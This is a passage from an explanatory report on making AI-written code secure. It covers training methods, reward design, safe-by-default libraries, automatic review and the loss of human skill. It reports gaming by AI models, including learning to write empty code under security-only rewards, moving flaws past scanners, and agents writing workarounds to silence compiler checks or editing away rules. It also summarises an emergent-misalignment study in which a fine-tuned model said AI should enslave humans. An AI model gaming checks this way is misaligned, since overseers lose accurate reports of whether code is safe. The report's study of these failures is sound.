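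Patir and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the model. A general security prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint pass rate on CWEval's short tasks from 60.5% to 72.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's only from 41.2% to 42.9%. More specific advice, which listed the security rules relevant to each task, raised the share of working code that was secure by 12.4 points, but more programs broke, and the joint pass rate fell by 1.1 points.

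Their largest gain came from running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent with access to files and a command line, which raised its joint pass rate on CWEval from 60.5% to 91.6%. Its rate on BaxBench's web applications rose less, from 34.2% to 41.8%.

### Blocking unsafe code as the model writes it

Constrained decoding limits which of a model's possible next tokens a tool may pick, without retraining the model. Suppose a model is partway through a database query and gives 60% to a token that starts joining in the visitor's text, 35% to a placeholder and 5% to everything else. If a rule forbids the first option, the tool rescales the rest, and the placeholder's chance becomes

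0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5%.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) uses rules that require or forbid certain tokens in a model's output, and applies them to 91 prompts covering 34 vulnerability classes. These rules suit flaws where the safe and unsafe versions differ in a few recognisable tokens. For example, a rule can require a placeholder in a query, forbid `md5` in code that stores passwords, or forbid React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Constrained decoding fits solved classes much better than missing authorisation, because a list of tokens can't specify which customers may see which invoices.

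Even for solved classes, the rules are hard to get right. A model that can't join strings with a plus sign may insert the visitor's text through Python's string formatting instead. Banning `md5` everywhere would break programs that use it harmlessly, for instance to check whether two files are identical. The researchers also wrote their rules prompt by prompt, knowing which flaw each prompt was likely to produce. A tool for everyday use would have to predict the likely flaw itself or apply every rule at once.

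Blocking tokens can also damage the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, reports that constrained decoding cut the share of tasks that Llama 3 8B solved from 82.2% to 72.2%. Another team found indentation faults in most of the code that two other models produced with the method, which matters in Python because indentation is part of the language. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so customers of closed models generally can't add it themselves.

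### Training on better examples

Training can make a model more likely to write the safe version. The simplest way is to remove flawed code from the training data, which cut security findings by 45% in an experiment by Improta and colleagues. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 database functions were unsafe. If a scanner flags 80% of the unsafe functions and none of the safe ones, removing the flagged functions leaves 120 unsafe and 400 safe. A model that reproduces those frequencies will write the unsafe version 23% of the time instead of 60%.

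Removing code can also discard useful material, such as the only examples of a rare library. A developer can instead keep the flagged functions but give each a quarter of the usual weight in training. The 480 flagged functions then count as 120. Adding the 120 unsafe functions that the scanner missed gives 240, and the unsafe share falls to 37.5%. Neither approach reduces flaws that the scanner can't detect.

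A more direct approach is to train on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, which uses a hand-checked set of such pairs to learn a prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt. The prefix steers the model towards secure code without changing the model's weights. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) followed with SafeCoder, which does change the weights, by mixing security examples into the general training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

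When SVEN and SafeCoder learn from a vulnerable function and its fixed version, they use only the code that differs between the two. In ordinary training, if a fix changes ten tokens of a 200-token function, 95% of the text the model trains on is identical in both versions.

SafeCoder's developers tested it on six models in 60 scenarios. About 90% of the resulting code was secure, roughly 30 points more than from models trained without it, and the models kept their general ability on standard tests. But the developers judged security by static analysis and used a different set of tasks to test whether code worked. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) argues that the usual tasks for testing whether code works are too simple to raise security problems. A method could therefore do well on both sets of tasks while breaking the programs in which security matters.

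Real pairs of vulnerable and fixed code are scarce, so *ProSec* (2024) generates synthetic ones. It creates programming requests likely to provoke a given class of flaw, gives them to the model being improved, and obtains repaired versions of the flawed answers. Preference training then raises the probability of the repaired version relative to the flawed one. The resulting dataset is seven times as large as SafeCoder's and targets mistakes that this particular model makes. The method also works on a finished model, so a company needn't repeat earlier training. However, in work that Kadam reviews, one team found a standard version of preference training ineffective until they focused it on the tokens relevant to security.

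### Rewarding code that both works and is secure

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple joint reward is

R = F × S,

where F is 1 if the program passes the functional tests and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if every attack on it fails and 0 otherwise. The next table applies this and three other rewards to the login function from the previous section. The scanner in the fourth column is a crude one that looks for string joining only inside the database call.

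| Program | Functional tests only | Attacks only | Functional tests and scanner | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query joined inside the database call | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query joined one line earlier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parameterised query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only security is rewarded, an empty program always scores 1. If 80% of the model's real attempts withstand the attacks, they score 0.8 on average, so training will push the model towards writing nothing. Under the joint reward, an empty program scores 0, while real attempts average 0.75 if 75% of them both work and are secure.

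This has happened with a similar reward. Kadam describes a study in which a model rewarded only for code quality learned to produce empty code or comments.

Using a scanner as the reward is much easier than writing attacks, but a model can earn full marks with unsafe code. In the third row of the table, it does this by moving the unsafe join to a line that the scanner doesn't check. A better scanner would catch that trick but miss others. In a user study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of code revisions that had passed CodeQL. Kadam also trained two of Google's Gemma models with a reward for passing tests without scanner findings. The training clearly reduced only the kinds of warning that the scanners counted, compared with choosing the best of several answers from the models before this training.

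The joint reward has its own drawback. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. With eight independent attempts and a 25% chance of success on each, all eight fail about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). For information exposure, where Wu and colleagues' models succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, all eight would fail about 95% of the time. With reinforcement learning, models will therefore improve most slowly on the flaws they handle worst, unless someone first supplies successful examples.

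*PurpCode* (2025) trains a model to reason about the user's intent, and then about safety, before it answers. In the paper's case study, models were asked for a program that runs arbitrary code with Python's `exec`. The response from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, mentioned the danger but included no protection. PurpCode-32B's program isolated the code and ran only snippets from a trusted list. The paper presents this as a complete answer, but it might not satisfy a user who needs to run arbitrary code.

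*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) introduces SecCoderX, which trains a code-writing model using rewards from a second model trained to find vulnerabilities. Each training task targets a known class of vulnerability, such as SQL injection. The second model analyzes what the code does, lists the flaws it might have, and checks for each one. Unlike many scanners, it can assess C code that doesn't compile. But it can make mistakes, which the code-writing model may learn to exploit.

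### Which gains survive a common test

The original papers used different models and tests, so their results can't be compared directly. Kadam therefore ran 66 methods, 29 of them meant to improve security, on one model, Gemma 4 31B, retraining it when a method required it. CWEval measured the joint pass rate by running the code, and CyberSecEval used fixed rules to flag insecure code. EvalPlus, a standard set of short programming problems, measured only whether code worked.

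Kadam also included a simple alternative, which asks the unmodified model for several answers, drops any that fail the examples in the prompt, and keeps the one with the fewest scanner warnings.

| Method | Works and is secure (CWEval) | Flagged as insecure (CyberSecEval) | Works (EvalPlus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 47.9% | 32.6% | 93.8% |
| Best of two answers | 55.4% | 27.3% | 90.6% |
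| Best of about four answers | 57.1% | 26.6% | 90.0% |
| Constrained decoding (about four calls) | 55.0% | 25.3% | 88.9% |
| SVEN | 55.0% | 24.9% | 85.1% |
| SafeCoder | 50.2% | 23.6% | 86.9% |
| PurpCode | 56.5% | 20.4% | 91.3% |
| SecCoderX | 57.0% | 22.0% | 94.0% |

SVEN, PurpCode and SecCoderX beat one ordinary answer on CWEval by seven to nine points. The typical margin of error was about six points, so some of their benefit seems real. SafeCoder's two-point gain could be chance, and it is far below the 30 points in the original tests. None of the four trained models clearly beat the better of two ordinary answers.

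Of the 29 security methods, 23 produced fewer flagged programs than the best of about four answers, but only six had a higher joint pass rate, so reducing warnings is evidently easier than producing code that is both working and secure.

Kadam's comparison somewhat disadvantages training, because a trained model needs only one answer, while the alternative needs at least two and a scanner. A company that serves millions of requests would benefit from a trained model that matched the best of two answers at half the running cost. The study also has a single author, whose employer funded it, and this comparison covers only one medium-sized model.

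PurpCode's result conflicts with another test. Patir and colleagues compared PurpCode with Qwen2.5-14B, the model it builds on, and found that the joint pass rate on CWEval fell from 41.2% to 30.3%. The secure share of working code barely changed, but the share of programs that worked fell from 68.9% to 51.3%. On BaxBench, the joint pass rate rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.6%. Kadam used the same method to train a newer model, so the drop on CWEval may come from one particular training run rather than the method itself.

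*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), an earlier retest, also found the older methods weaker than claimed. It tested SVEN, SafeCoder and a prompt-rewriting method on the same 180 Python tasks. Static analysis overstated their security by a factor of 7 to 21, and between 37% and 60% of the supposedly secure programs didn't work. The factor depends partly on the study's strict standard, which counted a program as secure only if two scanners, an AI judge and the tests all agreed. The share of broken programs is harder to attribute to that standard.

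### New kinds of flaw and broken programs

Training on SQL injection fixes might teach a model to keep data separate from commands in any code, or only to use placeholders in SQL queries. These comparisons don't show which, because none reports separate results for the vulnerability classes that each method trained on. SafeCoder's training set has 465 security examples from 23 classes, according to Tessa and colleagues, while CWEval covers 31, so at least eight classes in Kadam's test were missing from SafeCoder's training. SafeCoder also had the smallest gain of the four trained methods. This could mean that its training carried over poorly to new classes, but the small size of the training set could also explain it. A better test would leave SQL injection out of the training data and then measure how often the model's code is vulnerable to it.

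Carry-over matters less for solved classes of vulnerability, because developers already know which fixes to include. Patir and colleagues found that models most often applied the textbook defence, and blocked the attack with it, when there was a single well-defined defence, especially for SQL injection. A model trained with SafeCoder correctly passed a username and password to a query as separate values, but the same model failed to escape text in a web page.

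Whether security training makes models worse at writing working code depends on the method and the test. On EvalPlus, SVEN and SafeCoder scored seven to nine points lower than the model without security training, PurpCode scored about three points lower, and SecCoderX did not score lower. But on programming contests held after July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training, all four did at least as well as the model without security training. Kadam suggests that Gemma may have memorised some of the older problems, or was so close to a perfect score that it could hardly improve. Kadam also reports that the SecCoderX researchers found that earlier security training often cut the rate of code that was both safe and correct by 14% to 54%.

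### When insecure code changes more than the code

Training a model on insecure code can affect its behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a vulnerable program and no warning. They then asked it open questions on other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

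The researchers also trained one copy on secure code and another on the same insecure programs, but with requests in which the user asked for vulnerable code for a security class. Both copies' answers stayed normal, so the flaws alone didn't cause the change. It seems to have come from training the assistant to slip flaws into its answers to someone who hadn't asked for them.

A later OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. In models that had changed in this way, it found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in the training text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the bad behaviour more or less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. On this account, training on insecure answers leads the model to adopt the kind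 of character who would give them, and that character carries over to other subjects.

The experiments don't imply that training on ordinary public code makes models hostile. Most of its flaws are honest mistakes scattered among a great deal of sound code, and they don't appear as an assistant's replies. The risk is greater when a company trains an assistant on example answers it hasn't checked for security. Preference training also uses insecure answers, but it teaches the model to avoid them.

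### What the laboratories have disclosed

The leading laboratories appear to have said very little about whether they train their main models to write secure code. The methods described here come mostly from academic work on open models. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, recommend training agents to write code, test its security and repair it. They don't say that Qwen was trained this way.

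Newer models have nevertheless improved a great deal. On SusVibes, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet originally produced secure, working code for 10.5% of tasks, while Kadam reports a security score of 56.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the gain may not reflect better security, because the two runs may have used different agent software and the tasks have been public since 2025. Opus 5.5 produced working code for 94.6% of the tasks, so its code worked but was insecure on nearly four in ten.

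In Kadam's tests, the choice of model made more difference than any of the training methods. Joint pass rates on CWEval ranged from 45% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 75% for Opus 5.5, and across 13 models they correlated strongly (0.95) with scores on new programming contests. General improvement in programming could therefore explain most of the progress in security, but the companies with the best programming models may also do the most security training. Those companies could help settle this by publishing joint pass rates from just before and after any such training.

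## Can safe defaults and automatic review remove the problem?

Even the best models write old flaws, including when asked for secure code. Another way to protect software is to block those flaws before they get into it. If a project's tools block any build or merge that contains an unsafe database query, it matters little how often a model writes one. Where tools can't enforce a rule, a program can review each change and send flawed code back for repair.

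### Making SQL injection a build error

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a report from Google's security engineers, traces many persistent vulnerabilities to functions that are safe only if the programmer remembers to meet some condition. For example, an ordinary database function accepts any text as a query. It is safe only if none of that text came from a visitor, and the function can't check this because text includes no record of where it came from.

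Google's solution is to give trusted query text a type of its own. A type tells the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, what kind of value to expect. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* has a short version in the language Go. In simplified form, the library contains:

```go
type stringLiteral string

func (q *Query) AppendLiteral(text stringLiteral) { ... }
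```

In Go, a name that starts with a small letter is private to its own package, so code outside the library can't turn a variable into a `stringLiteral`. But Go converts fixed text automatically, which gives this result:

```go
q.AppendLiteral("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?")              // builds
q.AppendLiteral("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'") // error
```

The second line fails because `name` is a variable, so the joined text isn't fixed when the compiler runs. The programmer therefore has to use a placeholder.

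The rule also covers queries that a placeholder can't protect, such as one that lets users choose which column to sort by. The programmer has to pick from fixed pieces of text, such as `" ORDER BY date"` and `" ORDER BY price"`, and so ends up listing the permitted columns. If features like this explain why models did so badly on SQL injection in large projects, the rule would help most in those projects.

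A safe library only helps if developers and agents use it, so Google also runs an automatic check that rejects direct calls to the ordinary database function. The error message can point to the safe alternative. Some programs need to run arbitrary queries, such as a tool that lets people analyse their own data. For these, Google has a separate package named `unsafequery`, and a security engineer has to approve each new use. One engineer handles these requests part-time for hundreds to thousands of developers.

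Google applies the same idea to web pages. It has separate types for HTML that is safe to display and for addresses that are safe to open, and its templates escape ordinary text according to where it appears on the page. A template that loads a script from an address rejects any address supplied as plain text.

Kern reports that hundreds of Google's web applications built this way have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. The hundreds of applications that use the safe database library have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. These are Google's own figures, without a comparison group, and they don't separate AI-written code from human-written code. But the compiler applies the same rule to both, so the protection should carry over to AI-written code as long as agents don't work around the rule.

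### Memory-safe languages

Rust has a similar rule built into the language. Its compiler allows operations that could corrupt memory, such as reading from an unchecked address, only in blocks marked `unsafe`.

AI may be making such languages easier to adopt. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's designers, quotes a claim that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. He argues that Rust suits coding agents because its compiler catches many of their mistakes, though he acknowledges his bias. The Meta figure doesn't show how much of the new Rust replaced C or C++.

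The most detailed example of an AI-written move to Rust is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to convert about 535,000 lines from Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. The conversion took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

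About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%, are inside `unsafe` blocks, close to the 4% in Android's Rust code. Most of Bun's blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Claude doesn't seem to have used `unsafe` unusually often, and a project that calls so much C and C++ code can't avoid it.

Rust's guarantee also depends on the unsafe code underneath it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find several memory errors in the library that comes with Rust. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them.

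### How agents can get round the rules

Kern points out that a determined programmer could get around the query type. A function could take a visitor's text, look up each character in a table of fixed one-letter strings, and join the results. The compiler would accept this because every piece is fixed text. Kern says this isn't a significant problem at Google, since trusted developers are very unlikely to write something so obviously inappropriate. The method is meant for well-intentioned people who make mistakes.

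A coding agent may have no bad intentions either, but it could treat a build error as an obstacle to remove. The instructions for converting Bun therefore told agents not to use raw pointers "just to silence" Rust's checker, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner also found workarounds with suspiciously long comments defending them. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and says the problem stopped within hours.

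A more ordinary way to get around a rule is to use its official exceptions, or escape hatches. How well the rule works depends on how often agents use them. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 database queries with no rules in place and leaves 160 of them open to injection. The project then bans queries built by joining strings, except through an escape hatch. Because the difficult queries are the ones that use it, 75% of those are unsafe.

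| Share of queries using the escape hatch | Unsafe queries left |
|---|---|
| No rule | 160 |
| 2% | 15 |
| 10% | 75 |
| 20% | 150 |

At 20%, the rule achieves almost nothing unless somebody reviews the exceptions. Google says that only a small fraction of its queries use them.

The clearest counts of how often AI opts out of safe defaults come from studies of translating C into Rust. In *AdaTrans* (2026), a language model given no special help put `unsafe` blocks in only 1.05% of files, while an older rule-based translator put 97.94% of its lines in them. *CRUST-Bench* (2025) also found that unsafe code was rare, but it prompted models to avoid it. These rates may not hold for software that has to call C libraries, such as Bun.

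Rust also lets developers ban unsafe blocks from a whole library with one line, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) found that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, often added such lines to its translations but was still less reliable at producing memory-safe code. The line is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the code is sound.

Evidence on web pages is less direct. The audit of vibe-coded applications suggested that agents bypass React's automatic escaping, but it couldn't show whether they do so more often than people.

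### What models do when the default changes

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) shows how much a library's default can affect security. In some of its Python tasks, the prompt imported an unsafe loader for YAML files. The models whose code the researchers inspected mostly used that loader, and every program that used it was insecure. About one in five programs called the library's safe function instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, the models used a YAML loader that is safe by default.

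The results for the two languages reversed on a task that involved calculating an expression supplied as text. Python's standard library can parse an expression without running it, and the models usually used that feature. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, so the models mostly used `eval` or a similar command that runs the text as code.

The same models therefore produced safe or unsafe code depending on what each language offered. The YAML result probably exaggerates the difference, because the prompt steered the Python programs towards the unsafe loader. But a developer could easily have a file that already imports that loader.

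Old projects are harder to protect because existing code may depend on unsafe functions. A team that bans them has to rewrite every use or grant exceptions. An exception for a whole file also covers any code an agent adds later, and the agent may copy the unsafe code already there.

### Scanning, repairing and scanning again

Automatic review can check code that no build rule covers. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested a system that works in five steps:

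1. A Claude model writes a Python program from a short description.
2. Two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit, scan the program, while a separate call to a Claude model reviews it.
3. The system adds background to the reviewer's findings, including real examples of each flaw and advice on fixing it.
4. The model that wrote the program repairs it.
5. CodeQL and Bandit scan the new version.

Surikov used 26 descriptions covering nine vulnerability classes, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Four Claude models attempted each one ten times with only the reviewer's findings and ten times with the scanners' findings too.

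| Model | Findings per program before repair | After repair, reviewer only | After repair, reviewer and scanners | Programs with no findings, before and after* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 31% → 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 35% → 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 47% → 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 54% → 70% |

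*After repair with both the reviewer's and the scanners' findings.

Overall, findings fell by 42% with the reviewer alone and by 57% with the scanners' help. The larger figure is less impressive than it looks because the same scanners listed the problems and graded the repairs. A model could also pass the scans by moving a flaw to where they wouldn't detect it or by deleting the feature that contained it. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, which is a serious gap because other researchers found that asking models to criticise and improve their code broke many working programs.

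The repairs also added new kinds of finding in 15% to 22% of cases. With both sources of information, the four models made 1,040 repairs, which left about 600 findings. Surikov counted 278 new findings, so nearly half of those remaining may have come from the repairs. A second round of repairs might remove some of these, but it could add others.

Surikov doesn't give separate results for each vulnerability class, so it's unclear how well the system removed SQL injection. The study also lacks a comparison in which the models rewrote their programs without being given any findings, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

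### What AI reviewers catch

In the Bun project, two or more Claude reviewers checked each change. They saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a C library that would free it later. Rust also freed that memory automatically at the end of the block, so the C library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The program compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what the C library does. A reviewer spotted the error and suggested a fix.

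Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite and then broke. The regressions got past the reviewers and a test suite with about a million checks, though he doesn't describe them as security flaws. The team has fixed them all. It has also completed 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities. Sumner says the team dealt with the findings, but he doesn't say how many there were or how many were false alarms.

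Buyers would need those figures, but few are available for the AI reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* quotes Justin Cappos, a professor who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools. He said such tools had done better than expected at finding and fixing complex flaws, but he called many AI-written bug reports "a lot of junk".

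A reviewer can catch most flaws and still produce mainly junk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 code changes contain a flaw, and the reviewer catches 70% of them. That is about the rate at which agents identified copied flaws in their own C code when asked. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 safe changes, the share of its warnings that are real is

14 / (14 + 49) ≈ 22%.

If an automatic reviewer gives 49 false warnings for every 14 real ones, about 22% of its warnings are real. A team may stop reading them, or let an agent "repair" code that was already safe. If the reviewer wrongly flags only 1% of safe code, the share of real warnings rises to about 59%.

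AI is already the only recorded reviewer for many pull requests written by coding agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 57.6% were reviewed only by AI, 34.3% by both AI and people, and 8.1% only by people. So about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review, though maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment.

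### Six models are better than one

A reviewer is most useful if it doesn't share the author's blind spots. In Wu and colleagues' 450 coding-agent tasks, different models produced working, secure code on different tasks, which is some evidence that their blind spots differ.

| Who succeeded | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, the best single model | 113 | 25.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol, or both | 162 | 36.0% |
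| At least one of the six models | 198 | 44.0% |
| All six models | 19 | 4.2% |
| None | 252 | 56.0% |

The researchers infer that a second model reviewing the first would cover more than any single agent. This is plausible, but no model in this comparison reviewed another's code. The 44.0% is the share of tasks on which at least one of six separate attempts passed the hidden tests. A development team has no hidden tests to help it choose which attempt to keep. A reviewer would have to notice the flaw in another model's program and repair it without breaking anything.

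Some of the gain may also come from more attempts. Each model tried each task once, so the results don't show how many tasks Fable 5 would have solved at least once in six tries.

Review could still do better than these figures suggest. A model can often recognise a flaw that it would have written itself, so a reviewer might fix the code for some of the 252 tasks on which every model failed. A second model may not be necessary, since GPT-5.6-Sol alone, when given the security reminder, succeeded on slightly more tasks (46.2%) than all six models combined did without it.

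### Rules that no library can supply

Safe defaults and automatic review work best on classes of vulnerability that already have a standard fix, because that fix is the same in every program. For example, a compiler can guard against SQL injection by requiring fixed query text. Rules about which customers may see which invoices differ between programs, so they can't be built into a compiler.

Google calls access control "a tricky problem" because it often depends on the application. It recommends a framework that makes developers state an access rule for every request. That would catch an agent's failure to write a rule, but not a rule that gave any logged-in user access to an invoice only its owner should see. An AI reviewer would also have difficulty catching that mistake unless somebody had written down the access policy.

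Small projects could adopt some of Google's methods with little work. Google's *SafeSql* is a free Java library that checks query templates when the program compiles. Kern suggests that in a small project, a simple text search before each merge can be enough to block risky functions. The check should be stored where the coding agent can't edit it, because the agent could otherwise clear an error by deleting the rule. Languages that don't compile in advance offer less protection. Python, for example, has a `LiteralString` type for fixed text but doesn't enforce it when the program runs, so developers need a separate type checker to catch violations.

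Somebody still has to know that the protection exists and turn it on, and a person who builds an application by vibe coding is unlikely to do so. Services such as Lovable could do it for them by starting every new application with a safe database library and a check that blocks the unsafe calls.

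## What do the people overseeing AI-written code still need to know?

A team that relies on safe libraries and automatic review still needs someone who can choose the libraries, approve exceptions and notice when a check has stopped working. If AI writes most of the code, it's less clear how that person will learn to do this.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest. When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over. This requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Skills fade without use, and people barely remember classroom teaching they never apply. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations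 wouldn't have.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

A pilot may have only seconds to respond, but a code reviewer has time to look something up, try an attack or ask a colleague. The reviewer still has to suspect that something is wrong.

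Applied to AI-written code, the argument for keeping human expertise has four premises:

1. AI-written code still contains old flaws.
2. Recognising them takes knowledge that people gain by writing and repairing code.
3. Handing over that work erodes the knowledge, or stops newcomers from gaining it.
4. No tool fully replaces it.

Laboratory tests and live applications provide good evidence for the first premise. Baumann and colleagues also found that vibe-coded changes added 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines and removed only 0.08, with SQL injection among the types detected. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of the study. The figures come from a scanner and from developers who volunteered their logs, so they may not hold for everyone.

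### Does writing code teach people to spot old flaws?

Only two of the 14 developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched at work caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One knew enough to notice that an AI-written function for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit a stranger's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, a habit anyone could pick up in a minute, and it raised a risk he hadn't considered, that attackers could overload the service.

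The researchers found that developers who started work before AI tools became common did no better than those who started later, but nobody in the study had more than five years' experience. The six developers in the "pre-AI" group were supposed to have started before 2022, yet three of them had only two or three years' experience when the researchers recruited them in the winter of 2025–26. Two of the 14 developers succeeded, so the true success rate for similar developers could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Neither problem in the study involved a type of vulnerability that had largely been solved.

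The second premise also has a weakness when applied to solved vulnerability classes. People learn from mistakes that crash a program, because they have to find out why. But a database query built by joining strings can return the right results, so a programmer can write such queries for years without discovering the flaw. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, 21% of the programs written without AI were open to SQL injection and 79% to cross-site scripting. None of the 44 professionals tested by Mousavi and colleagues wrote fully secure code, whatever their background.

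Programmers are more likely to learn about these flaws from a teacher, a colleague's comment or an actual attack than from writing code by hand. Writing code helps them understand what a program does, but they also need to see how somebody could break it.

### Learning a library with and without AI

The best experiment on the third premise is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

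The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67% in its summary, a gap of 17 percentage points, but its chart shows the second average as about 65%. Based on the effect size in the paper, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly 12 percentage points either way. AI probably did reduce learning, but the reduction could be small or very large.

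The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how the library worked. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Results varied greatly with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns from screen recordings:

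| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

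People who asked the AI for explanations did about as well as people who worked without AI. But they chose to ask, so they may already have been keener to learn. The groups were also very small.

The trial measured what people remembered right after tasks that took at most 35 minutes, and none of the questions were about security. Shen and Tamkin haven't tested whether the effect is larger with coding agents, but they expect it to be, because agents need even less involvement from the user than a chat assistant does.

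Two other studies link the harm to AI that replaces practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles with AI help on request, and tested them without it before and afterwards. Their skills improved less when the AI had done the reasoning for them. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and linked them to entrants in two competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with people getting into those competitions if they used AI to support their practice, but not if they used it to replace practice. Yao's study was observational, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

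AI can also help people do work they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described doing such work. Some also said they had learned new skills. The survey didn't test what they could do without the AI.

### Which expertise helps when an agent writes the code?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model rated the user's expertise in each session's task, from novice to expert. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing Python.

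The main measure was verified success, which meant the model classified the user's aim as achieved and identified firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's approval. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level and above reached it in 28% to 33%. These rates compare sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

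Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

This is poor evidence about security, because a program open to SQL injection can pass its tests, please its user and count as a success. The model's expertise ratings may also be partly circular, because they were based in part on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which could depend on how well the session was going.

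In the study, people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Whether to use a placeholder for user input or join the input into the SQL query is an execution decision. Most users therefore get plenty of practice at deciding what the program should do, but little at the choices that cause SQL injection.

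### Does an expert's skill fade?

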